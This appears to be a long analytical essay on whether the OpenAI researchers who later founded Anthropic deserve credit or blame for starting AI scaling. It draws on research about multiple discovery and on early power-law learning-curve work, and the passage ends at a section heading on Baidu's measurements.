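# Who deserves credit or blame for AI scaling: multiple discovery and the role of safety-motivated researchers

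## The dispute over who started AI scaling

Scaling means improving a neural network by enlarging the model, its training data and the computation used to train it. Much of the progress behind current chatbots and AI agents came from scaling. Between 2017 and 2020, a group of researchers at OpenAI helped show that the gains from scaling follow predictable curves. They then led the work on GPT-3, a language model roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Some of them already feared that advanced AI could do great harm, and several left to found Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. People have since argued about whether these researchers deserve credit for a discovery or blame for a race, and whether either matters much if somebody else would soon have done the same.

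### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the program repeatedly makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce its error. A language model predicts the next word in a text (strictly, the next word fragment), and its average error over many predictions measures how well it has learned. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

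A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. Researchers train a series of small models, plot the error of each and fit a line through the points, then extend the line to sizes nobody has tried. The formula is usually a power law, y = a·x^b.

For example, the light that reaches a page from a bare bulb falls with the square of the distance, so b is −2. Moving the book from one metre away to two cuts the light to a quarter, and moving it from two metres to four cuts it to a quarter again. Doubling x multiplies y by the same factor whatever the starting point, and the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each step stands for a multiplication by ten.

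For neural networks the exponent is much closer to zero. Suppose the error falls as the amount of data to the power −0.1, which is about right for language models. Ten times the data then cuts the error by roughly a fifth, since 10^−0.1 is about 0.79, and halving the error takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the data. The gains are dependable but very expensive. A company that trusts the line has a reason to spend a thousand times more than it does now, which a company that doesn't trust it will regard as waste.

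The scaling hypothesis is the bolder claim that scaling simple, general networks is enough, or nearly enough, to produce broad intelligence. One can accept the law and reject the hypothesis, because the law describes prediction error and doesn't specify which abilities a low error will bring. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it still seemed possible in 2019 that logical reasoning, long-term memory or the handling of images as well as text would be "walls" that scaling could not get past. The disagreement has continued. A profile of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Big Technology (2025) described him as perhaps the purest believer in scaling among the heads of AI research. It contrasted him with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who both thought that human-level AI needed further breakthroughs. Amodei has told the Dwarkesh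 Podcast that he holds the same hypothesis he held in 2017.

### From 2012 to GPT-3

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, win the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a large neural network that they trained on two graphics processors. The result turns much of the field towards neural networks.
- 2014: Baidu, the Chinese search company, gives the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build an AI team. Amodei joins it in November. The team's speech-recognition systems improve steadily with more data, more computation and larger models.
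- 2015–2016: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever found OpenAI, partly out of concern that Google might come to control the technology. Amodei, unsure about the new organisation, spends ten months at Google Brain, Google's research division, before he joins OpenAI in 2016.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, a network design that trains faster than its predecessors and allows much larger models. In December a team at Baidu publishes power-law results for several kinds of task.
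- 2018: OpenAI releases GPT, its first large language model, which uses the transformer.
- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2, essentially the same model about ten times larger. Some of its researchers start fitting scaling laws to language models.
- 2020: OpenAI's researchers publish their scaling laws in January and GPT-3 in May. In December Amodei and a group of colleagues leave.

### The people at issue

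Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, and five of them matter most to this dispute. Dario Amodei, who had moved from physics into biology before he came to AI, became a research director at OpenAI and led the GPT-3 project. Jared Kaplan, a professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University, led the research on scaling laws, and Sam McCandlish, also a physicist, worked on it with him. Tom Brown, one of OpenAI's first twenty employees, is the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, worked on policy. Kaplan had shared a house with Amodei and his sister Daniela, another founder, before the OpenAI years, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

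There is fairly good evidence that Amodei worried about safety at the time. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how AI systems might misbehave by accident. At OpenAI he ran both the safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, two activities that critics now treat as opposed.

His motives were mixed, though, and concern about safety was not the first of them. From here on, a "safety-motivated researcher" means someone who entered or stayed in AI research largely to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. According to Big Technology, Amodei entered the field for a different reason, which was that problems in biology seemed too complex for human researchers to solve unaided. His father had died in 2006 of an illness that killed half its patients, and within four years 95 per cent of them could be cured. Amodei resents the suggestion that he wants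 to slow progress down. He saw the smooth gains from scaling at Baidu, and his interest in safety grew later, at Google. In Clark's telling, Amodei's belief in scaling produced much of his fear. Clark told the same outlet that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work, and that anyone who assumes this "can't help but be concerned".

Some colleagues saw Amodei's focus on safety as a route to control of the company. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist who has written a history of the period, disagreed. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he called Amodei's argument genuine and traced it to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep it secret, and then pressed the American government to build the bomb before Germany could. If Roose is right, Amodei's idea of safety included building a dangerous thing first. His sincerity is then a weaker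 defence than it might seem, because a critic can accept his motive and still think the strategy was a mistake.

The evidence for the other four is thinner. Clark, as OpenAI's policy director, defended its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months for fear of misuse. In 2020, when Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, Kaplan proposed that people at OpenAI who shared their views on safety should start a company together, according to Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese article on Roose's book. This is some evidence of Kaplan's views in the year of GPT-3, but little evidence of why he began to study scaling. Brown was a co-author, with Amodei, of a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. But the same technique later made chatbots pleasant to use and easy to sell, and Anthropic acknowledges that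 people in the field often debate whether its development "really" counted as safety research, though the company believes it did. There is almost no public record of McCandlish's own views before 2020.

Later statements by the founders fill part of this gap. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, quotes Amodei as saying that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI believed that more compute would keep improving models almost indefinitely, and that scaling alone would not give them the right values. The founders also told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* that they left to build a company that put safety first. Both statements come from people explaining a company they had already founded. They are decent evidence of what the group believed when it left in December 2020, but weaker evidence of what each member believed in 2017 or 2019.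 The five also look like a distinct group largely because they later joined the same company; in 2019 they worked alongside many colleagues who stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere.

Two of those colleagues, Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, complicate the claim that "the safety people" produced scaling, because they may not have shared Amodei's reasons. Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 ImageNet result and a co-founder of OpenAI, believed in large networks long before GPT-3, but his best-known work on safety dates from 2023, when he helped lead a team on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Radford is the first author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, and he has said very little in public about his motives. Neither he nor Sutskever joined Anthropic.

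### Two accounts of the race

On one account, this group started the race to scale AI. In 2017 most AI researchers built specialised systems for particular problems such as translation, speech or games, and Google did little with the transformer that its own staff had invented. OpenAI used the design and kept enlarging the result. Roose, who published an internal memo that Amodei wrote in 2017, suggests that it "may have started the AI race" because it led OpenAI to scale up its language models to test his idea. Critics within the AI safety movement go further, arguing that the group, having convinced itself, pointed every competitor towards the same investment by publishing its scaling curves and its description of GPT-3. Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the memo had changed their minds about scale, which is good evidence of its influence, but only inside that laboratory. Roose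 also released the memo the day before his book came out, when he had an incentive to stress its importance.

The opposing account holds that scaling would have happened anyway. Baidu had published power-law results in 2017, Google was already training very large models, and the computation used for the largest AI systems was growing about tenfold a year. This last figure comes from Anthropic's own history of the period, which places the trend before the scaling laws of 2019. If that is right, removing five people would have delayed events somewhat and changed little else. But that delay could have been six months or five years, with very different implications for credit and blame. The tenfold yearly growth also depended on decisions by particular laboratories, including OpenAI. Clark has told Big Technology that it all felt "inevitable" to people on the inside, but the reason he gave was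 that they had done the scaling laws and could see the path to good models. This explains why they were confident the method would work, but it isn't evidence that anyone else was about to try it.

The two accounts are compatible, because the group may have caused the race that took place even if others were about to cause a similar one.

Anthropic clearly leans towards crediting its founders for their part in scaling. It says that in the mid-2010s some of them noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and theorised that the total budget for training compute might be the most important ingredient in performance. In 2019 several future founders "made this idea precise by developing scaling laws". The same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic says was "justified in part by these results". The company calls GPT-3 arguably the first modern large language model.

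In this passage, the company makes the modest claim of having achieved precision in 2019, though in the next paragraph it refers to "the discovery of scaling laws". It mentions no earlier work by others, and it asserts a causal link between the laws and GPT-3 that an outsider could not easily have established. The company sells AI models and benefits from presenting its founders as the first to understand scaling, which is a reason for caution about its claim to priority. Its claim about the causal link carries more weight because it runs partly against the company's interest. Anyone who wants to blame the founders for the race will quote that sentence first. Big Technology also reports that OpenAI put Amodei in charge of GPT-3, although its profile rests partly on interviews with Amodei and his friends.

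The same document states that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies, and that Anthropic generally does not publish work on improving capabilities, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. The document does not apply this standard to the 2020 papers, which would be hard to justify under it.

### Five things that "the scaling insight" can mean

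Much of the quarrel persists because the two sides use the same words for different achievements. At least five are in play.

1. Bigger is better. A larger network with more data tends to beat a smaller one. This is a rule of thumb, and many researchers had picked it up from experience by the early 2010s. It gives no forecast of how much better the larger network will be.

2. Error falls as a power law in data. This is a quantitative claim that anyone with enough computers can check: train the same kind of model on one, two, four and eight portions of data, and see whether the errors lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. If they do, the line gives an estimate of how much data a chosen level of error will require.

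3. A joint law for model size, data and compute says how to spend a budget. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each word fragment that the model reads. With a fixed budget, therefore, a developer who doubles the model must halve the text. A law in data alone cannot say whether that exchange is worth making. A law that covers both quantities can, because it gives the error for every possible split of the budget, and the developer picks the lowest.

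4. The scaling bet is the decision to spend heavily on one much larger general model before anyone knows what it will be able to do. A scaling law makes the bet less risky, since it forecasts the error. It does not forecast whether the model will write working code or interest a single customer, and someone still has to commit the money and the machines. The people responsible for a bet include managers and funders, who need not have discovered anything.

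5. The public demonstration is the event that made others follow. Competitors do not need a formula in order to react to a system that works. GPT-3 is one candidate: independent researchers told the New York Times in 2020 how much its ability to code, summarise and translate had surprised them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the other. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, takes the second view, that Anthropic's founders kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting a race and that their old company started it anyway. Anthropic gives a consistent account, in which it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. On this dating the race began almost two years after the five had left OpenAI, although with a product that descended from the model they had built there.

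How much credit Baidu's laboratory deserves depends on what counts as starting AI scaling. Greg Diamos, an early member, argued for hiring Amodei in 2014 because of some code Amodei had written at Stanford, and later called the regularity behind scaling the most significant discovery he had ever seen. The laboratory is one of many groups that can claim to have noticed that bigger was better, and Amodei worked there at the time. It also has a strong claim to credit for publishing power laws in data for modern neural networks in 2017, but Amodei had left by then. Credit for the joint law goes to Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors at OpenAI, who published it in January 2020. Baidu has no claim to the scaling bet, since it had lost much of its talent to turf battles and did not follow its own result with a language model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI built one.

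Baidu's earlier publication is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI discovered the power law in data. But most critics who say OpenAI started a race mean that it bet on scaling and demonstrated that it worked, and Baidu's earlier publication does not answer that charge. It may even support the critics slightly, because it shows that a laboratory could know the scaling curve and still not build the model.

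## What research on simultaneous invention can and cannot show

The argument that somebody else would soon have scaled AI is a new case of an old argument about discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out the calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the patent office at almost the same time. Sociologists call it a multiple discovery, or a multiple, when two or more people or groups make the same finding without learning it from each other. If most discoveries are multiples, removing one discoverer changes little, and the five people from OpenAI look much less important. There is good evidence that multiples happen, but concluding from it that AI scaling would have happened anyway takes several further steps, some of which are weak.

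### From a list of cases to a theory

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list, with about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They reasoned that an invention requires able people and existing knowledge and tools. Because any large population contains able people, they argued, its timing depends mostly on the knowledge and tools available. For example, once boats and steam engines exist, someone will build a steamboat.

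Robert Merton, who helped found the sociology of science, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that multiples suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. People who cite Merton on AI tend to forget the condition about attention. The knowledge and tools were clearly available by 2018, since anyone could read the transformer paper and buy graphics processors. It is much less clear that enough people were paying attention to scale, given how many laboratories were still building specialised systems.

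Merton's earlier paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), claimed more boldly that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team has made, and Merton held that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation. He argued that they occur because publication stops rivals. A chemist who is six months away from a result and then reads it in a journal drops the project, so the discovery is recorded as a singleton. Merton also observed that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be odd if they did not expect others to be close behind. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke counts such observations about behaviour among the more plausible arguments for Merton's view.

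Hardly anything could refute the claim, because even a finding made only once can be counted as one that others would have made too if publication hadn't stopped them. The best evidence therefore comes from discoveries that nobody heard about, since no announcement could have kept others from repeating them. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many results unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. His case is strong evidence, but it is biased in the theory's favour, because historians most easily recognise a discovery in an old notebook when later science has already given it a name.

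Merton, a strong advocate of the idea of multiple discovery, still thought exceptional people mattered. He described a genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". Without that person, many lesser scientists would have to fill the gaps one by one, which would take time. So on his account, individuals make discoveries happen earlier. In an argument about a race, the timing may be what people care about most.

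As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, lists also can't show how often several people have the same idea at once, only that it can happen. Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples and recorded the ones they found. Nobody kept a list of the discoveries that were made only once, or could have kept one of those that were never made.

### A model in which luck produces the multiples

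Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that luck alone could produce a catalogue like Merton's. In his analogy, a thousand blindfolded people (researchers) each reach for one of a thousand apples (potential discoveries) on a tree. Two or three people reach for some of the same apples, and no one reaches for about 368 of them. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist, developed the idea in a series of papers beginning in 1978.

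The mathematics is short. Suppose that n researchers could make a given discovery, and that each has a small chance p of making it whatever the others do. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when n is large and p is small. Write μ for np, the average number of finders per discovery. The chance of exactly k finders is then

P(k) = e^(−μ)μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians also use for such things as the number of misprints on a page.

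The formula's only unknown is μ, which can be estimated from the ratio of triplets (three finders) to doublets (two finders). This avoids having to count the discoveries that nobody made, which is impossible, or the singletons, which are far too numerous to list. Under the formula, this ratio should be P(3)/P(2) = μ/3, so μ is three times the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets. Writers usually give figures of 179 doublets and 51 triplets for Merton's 1961 collection, which makes μ = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85.

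| Finders | Share of potential discoveries | Number, if there are 179 doublets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 490 |
| One | 36.4% | 419 |
| Two | 15.5% | 179 |
| Three | 4.4% | 51 |
| Four or more | 1.1% | 13 |

On these figures, about 43 per cent of the discoveries that were within reach are never made. For any given discoverer, the chance that at least one other person would also have made the same discovery is about 57 per cent, or 1 − e^(−μ), since the model treats researchers' successes as independent. This is higher than the share of completed discoveries that are multiples, which is about 37 per cent, because each multiple has more than one finder. A randomly chosen discoverer is therefore more likely to be part of a multiple than a randomly chosen discovery is to be one.

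A catalogue would therefore be expected to contain hundreds of multiples even if over two-fifths of possible discoveries were never made. For a discovery to be 95 per cent certain, the mean would have to be about 3, since e^(−3) is about 0.05, and triplets would then be as common as doublets. Merton's collection has fewer than a third as many triplets as doublets. Simonton took the model's fit as evidence against the idea that the spirit of an age dictates its discoveries. For the scaling dispute, this means that even if AI research is full of multiples, that fact by itself does not raise the chance that someone else would have done the OpenAI researchers' work much above 50 per cent.

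### Where the model can fail

The 57 per cent deserves little trust as a number, because real research breaks most of the assumptions behind it.

The most damaging assumption is that every discovery has the same average number of finders. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of potential discoveries are obscure, averaging 0.1 finders each, and one-tenth are popular, averaging 1. This mixture gives about 50 triplets for every 179 doublets, so a historian could not tell it apart from Merton's collection. Yet 85 per cent of the potential discoveries in it are never made. The chance that somebody else would have found an idea is 63 per cent if it is popular and under 10 per cent if it is obscure. An average over all of science is therefore little help with a particular case unless we know which kind of idea it was.

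Some evidence suggests that means do differ in this way. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples and found a long tail, meaning that discoveries with very many finders are more common than the Poisson formula predicts. This would be expected if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract very few. They still agree with Merton's main point that breakthroughs come from historical conditions more than from individual genius.

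Missing records push the estimate the other way. If historians know of only one finder in three, the counts still follow a Poisson distribution, but the true mean is about 2.6, and only about 8 per cent of discoveries go unmade. Merton's disappointed chemist is one such missing finder. A defender of inevitability can therefore accept the chance model and argue that the catalogue omits most of the people who were on their way to a discovery. That may be right, but the catalogue can't confirm it. Fame also distorts the records. Eminent scientists attract the credit for shared work, which Merton called the Matthew effect, and discoveries rarely carry the name of whoever came first, a pattern known as Stigler's law.

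Researchers also affect one another. A rumour of success can spur on a rival laboratory, and a publication can make it stop. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a version of the model in which each finding makes further ones less likely, and Simonton replied in 1986 with a defence of the simpler version. I think the number of candidates matters more for a case like scaling. The Poisson formula assumes so many that removing one makes no difference. If only three laboratories can afford an experiment, and the mean number of successes is still 0.85, each has about a 0.283 chance of succeeding. Without one of them, the chance that at least one of the other two succeeds is 49 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under the Poisson formula.

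The model also doesn't represent when a discovery is made, which is a serious omission for a question about delay. It counts the people who reach a discovery before word of it spreads, and "nobody makes it" means only that nobody made it in that period. An idea that everyone missed in one decade may be easy to find in the next, when the tools are cheaper.

### How often ordinary findings come twice

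Several researchers have since tried to find the missing denominator by counting all the findings in a field, and Clancy's review collects their results. The cleanest count comes from structural biology, where teams submit their model of a protein to a shared database before publishing it, so the database records a team's work even if a rival finishes first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues identified 3,488 technical terms that were new to the field and that later papers adopted. Of these, 197 (5.6 per cent) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this share is too high because the same author may have written both papers.

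Using 2.9 per cent in the Poisson formula lowers the mean from 0.85 to about 0.06, and the chance that somebody else would have made a given discovery from 57 per cent to about 6. The difference comes almost entirely from the sample. Merton's cases are famous discoveries, while the protein database holds everything, including many proteins that few people were in a hurry to understand. The database also captures only rivals whose work overlapped closely in time, so 6 per cent is too low an estimate of the chance that anyone else would *ever* have made the discovery.

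Clancy estimates the chance of later discovery by supposing that a researcher abandons an idea and that the risk of somebody else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year. The chance that nobody has published it after t years is (1 − p)^t, where p is the yearly risk. After twenty years, this chance is between 54 and 67 per cent, so on these assumptions an ordinary paper would more likely than not still have no replacement.

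Important ideas are less likely to go undiscovered, at least when people can see that they are important. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using only facts available before anyone started work on it. More promising proteins had more teams working on them, and the most crowded group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. To illustrate the effect of competition, Clancy assumes a 10 per cent yearly risk of being beaten to an important result, which lowers the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years to 12 per cent. He thinks the discoveries that could easily have been missed are those whose importance became clear only afterwards, because few people were trying to make them.

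This finding is the most useful in the literature for the dispute about scaling, though it doesn't obviously favour either side. Everyone can now see that scaling language models was important. The chance that someone else would have done it depends on how many people could see that in 2018, and the two sides disagree about how many could.

The First World War provided a rough test of what happens when scientists lose touch with each other's work. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers on the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. If discoveries came when they were due, regardless of communication, the two sides should have kept producing similar work.

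The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose members, including Vladimir Arnold, opened up subjects that Americans had done comparatively little with. When the border opened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and found that people there had done a lot of work on such questions. But Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics does not seem to have transformed the quality of American work. This may mean that the biggest ideas had already crossed the border or had been discovered on both sides. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust and the branches are not. I think the evidence about the trunk is weaker than the evidence about the branches, because it rests on the absence of a visible transformation.

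### Whether two people found the same thing

All these counts assume that someone can tell when two findings are the same. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, examined a famous case of multiple discovery in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). Between about 1830 and 1850, twelve Europeans grasped some essential part of the idea that energy changes its form but never disappears. Four of them, including James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated a general principle and tied it to measurements. Some of the others worked out only that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate. Others believed that heat, light, electricity and motion were expressions of a single force, but gave no quantities. Kuhn argued that hardly any two of these men said the same thing. They look like co-discoverers because later physicists read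 them with the finished principle in mind and pick out the sentences that fit.

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). A person counts as a discoverer only if the idea was the central message of their work, which they stressed and built on, rather than a remark that a later reader can pick out. He applied the rule to John Maynard Keynes, whose *General Theory* of 1936 explained how an economy can settle into lasting unemployment. Admirers of Michał Kalecki and of a group of Stockholm economists had claimed that they found the same theory independently. Patinkin concluded from their work that their central messages were different, so by his rule this was not a multiple discovery.

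The way a discovery is described can determine whether it counts as multiple before anyone examines the evidence. Dozens of people discovered that "bigger is better", but only one group may have discovered the joint scaling law. People will prefer the broad description if they want to minimize OpenAI's part and the narrow one if they want to enlarge it, whether to praise or to blame.

I don't think there is one correct level, because the right level depends on the purpose of the comparison. Patinkin's rule suits the question of credit, because it seems wrong to reward someone for a sentence whose importance they missed. It is too strict for the question of what would have happened otherwise, because a laboratory that trained an equally impressive model on a hunch would count as a replacement. Kuhn's case can also be read with this second question in mind. If twelve people each held a piece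 of energy conservation, the principle would probably still have been found without any one of them, even though no two had made the same discovery.

In their study of 40 million articles, Li and colleagues count two papers as a multiple when each independently displaces the same older paper, so that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the one it built on. This test works at a scale that no historian could manage. But two papers can displace the same predecessor for different reasons, as when a new drug and a new vaccine both make an old treatment obsolete. The test therefore detects substitutes better than identical findings, which makes it more useful for asking what would have happened without one of the papers than for assigning credit.

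### Inventors, patents and twin papers

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, extended the argument to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He examined landmark inventions, including the telegraph, the telephone, the electric light and the aeroplane, and argued that nearly all of them came from several people working at about the same time. The exceptions were often lucky accidents. This challenges the rationale for patent law, which grants a monopoly on the theory that the public would otherwise have gone without the invention. If a rival was months away, the public paid monopoly prices to get the invention only months sooner.

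John Howells and Ron Katznelson answered that Lemley had the history wrong in important cases. Their dispute over Thomas Edison's lamp is partly about whether different people's inventions were the same, a question Kuhn also raised. Many people had made electric lamps that glowed, but Edison's had a thin carbon filament of high electrical resistance, which made it practical to light a whole district from one station. Far fewer people count as inventors if the invention is described as "a lamp that an electricity company could sell" rather than "an electric lamp". Language models before and after GPT-3 are a fairly close parallel.

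Patent records give another check on how common simultaneous invention is. Until 2013 the United States awarded patents to the first to invent rather than the first to file, and the patent office ran a special procedure when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of about 0.02 per cent, even if every dispute was a true case of simultaneous invention. He also roughly estimates, from rejected applications, that people reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over a later decade. Neither figure refutes Lemley, who was writing about landmark inventions rather than the average patent, but they do show that his examples tell us little about invention in general.

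A reward such as a patent can also cause the simultaneous inventions that make it seem unnecessary. Two inventors competing for a patent might both stop if there were no patent, even though the loser would have kept working without the winner. Similarly, two AI companies may look like independent backups for each other when both are spending money because of the same earlier success.

Michaël Bikard's 2020 collection of "idea twins" offers a more systematic way of finding multiples in science. When two papers report the same result, later authors tend to cite them side by side in one pair of brackets. Bikard wrote a program to search PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs that were repeatedly cited this way. Each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three articles that cited both had to be available in full, so that the program could locate the citations in the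 text. It found 10,927 pairs. The twins have very similar wording and were published close together in time. Many appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way for editors to acknowledge a shared discovery.

This is better evidence than a historian's list that two papers made the same discovery, because it draws on the judgement of many specialists who had no stake in the argument. It is poor evidence of how often simultaneous discovery happens. PubMed holds about 29.3 million papers, so there are fewer than four pairs for every ten thousand papers, but most papers could never have qualified, and nobody seems to know how many could. If only one in a hundred could, the same count would give nearly four pairs for every hundred eligible papers. The method also doesn't show whether the discoveries were independent, because two laboratories whose papers appear back to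 back may have known about each other for months and agreed to publish together.

### Four tests for a particular case

General rates of simultaneous invention can't show whether scaling would have happened without the people who did it. That takes evidence about the specific case. The literature suggests checking whether the findings were the same, whether people reached them independently and at about the same time, and whether someone else would have made the discovery if they hadn't.

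A researcher can test whether two works made the same finding by stating it in one sentence, at the level of detail on which the credit or blame depends, and then checking whether both works, as they stood at the time, contain it. The sentence should be written before the search, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the wording until the preferred answer appears.

To show that two groups made a discovery independently, one has to rule out contact through shared papers, staff, reviewers or gossip, and the finders' own accounts are not enough to do this. When the Royal Society investigated the calculus dispute in 1712, it published a report in favour of Newton that Newton himself had written. Dated documents are better evidence. Darwin had written an essay on natural selection by 1844, long before Wallace's letter of 1858 reached him, so his claim doesn't depend on his honesty. Even partial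 contact matters, because a laboratory that hears only that a very large model works has learned the most valuable fact about it and no longer has to wonder whether the money will be wasted. In the scaling case, Amodei's time at Baidu is an obvious place to look for contact.

How close together two discoveries must be to count as simultaneous depends on how long the work takes. In the clearest cases, the gap is much shorter than the time the work took. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* gives the example of Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France, who in 1886 independently found the same cheap way of refining aluminium with electricity. Neither had time to read about the other's method and then develop his own. About twenty-five months separate Baidu's power-law paper from OpenAI's. That is long enough for one group to read the other's results, plan a study and carry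 it out, so the dates alone are no evidence of a multiple discovery. But they are close enough to suggest that the field was ready for the finding.

Whether someone else would have made the discovery is the hardest question to answer and the most important for assigning blame. The best evidence is an actual second discoverer who was already at work. Without one, a historian has to show that another group had the knowledge, means and intention. The answer should estimate how long the discovery would have been delayed. If the chance of a replacement appearing is 10 per cent each year, the average wait is ten years. If it is 50 per cent, the average wait is two years, yet people might call the discovery "inevitable" in both cases. Means matter more as research becomes more expensive. *Classics in Historiography of Science* observes that physicists may know what they would look for with a larger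 particle collider and still go without one because nobody will pay for it. Scaling AI also required funding, so a rival's 2020 budget is better evidence than its opinion about scale.

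## Tracing who found the power laws first

The published papers can settle part of the dispute, because each team reported what it varied, over what range, and which formula it fitted. Before any of these teams, researchers had found straight lines on logarithmic axes, the sign of a power law. Baidu's researchers published power laws for the amount of training data in four kinds of task about two years before OpenAI published them for language. A group based mainly at MIT published a formula combining model size and data four months before OpenAI did. OpenAI's researchers added training compute, a much wider range of model sizes, and a tested rule for dividing a compute budget. In 2022 DeepMind found that this rule was badly wrong.

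### Learning curves before deep learning

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new examples falls as its training set grows. Theorists derived power-law learning curves decades ago. In the simplest case, someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from repeated flips. The error shrinks as the number of flips to the power −0.5, so halving it takes four times as many flips. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the Baidu paper at the center of the argument about priority, proves this case in an appendix. It also surveys earlier theories, most of which predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1.

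With an exponent of −0.5, ten times more data cuts the error by 68 per cent. No practical system in Baidu's main results improved that fast, and the language models improved much more slowly. So the theorists were right to predict a power law but wrong about its exponent, which determines how much more data is needed for a given reduction in error.

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs used the curve to forecast how well neural networks would perform. Because training on a full collection of handwritten digits was slow, they trained each network on smaller portions and fitted the formula a + b/m^α to the results, where m is the number of examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They then used the formula to predict how each network would do if trained on the full set. Scaling researchers still follow this procedure. Neither Baidu's paper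 nor the MIT group's cites the Bell Labs work, which is weak evidence that people found the idea more than once.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained programs on portions of a billion-word collection to choose between easily confused words, such as "principle" and "principal". Hestness and colleagues wrote that the results "appear to show" a power law, so the formula seems to be a later reading of the curves. Under Patinkin's rule, which counts only a work's central message, Banko and Brill would get less credit for the formula than for showing how much a very large collection of text helps.

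Baidu's speech team published Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, in December 2015. Amodei's name comes first on the paper because the list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show that he led the work. The team kept the model at 68 million parameters and varied how much of its 11,940 hours of speech it used for training. Hestness and colleagues describe the fall in the word error rate, the share of words the system gets wrong, as a power law. Amodei had therefore co-written a paper containing a power law in data four years before he co-wrote OpenAI's scaling laws paper, though in a different field and with the model size fixed.

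In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google reported instead that accuracy in recognising images rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose that ten times more data lowers an error of 40 per cent to 32. Under a logarithmic rule, each further tenfold increase takes off another eight points, giving 24 and then 16. Under a power law, it takes off another fifth, giving 25.6 and then 20.5. The two rules are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but the logarithmic one reaches zero error after five tenfold increases. Hestness and colleagues, at another large laboratory, described similar evidence as a power law that same year and called Google's conclusion curious.

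### Baidu's measurements across four tasks

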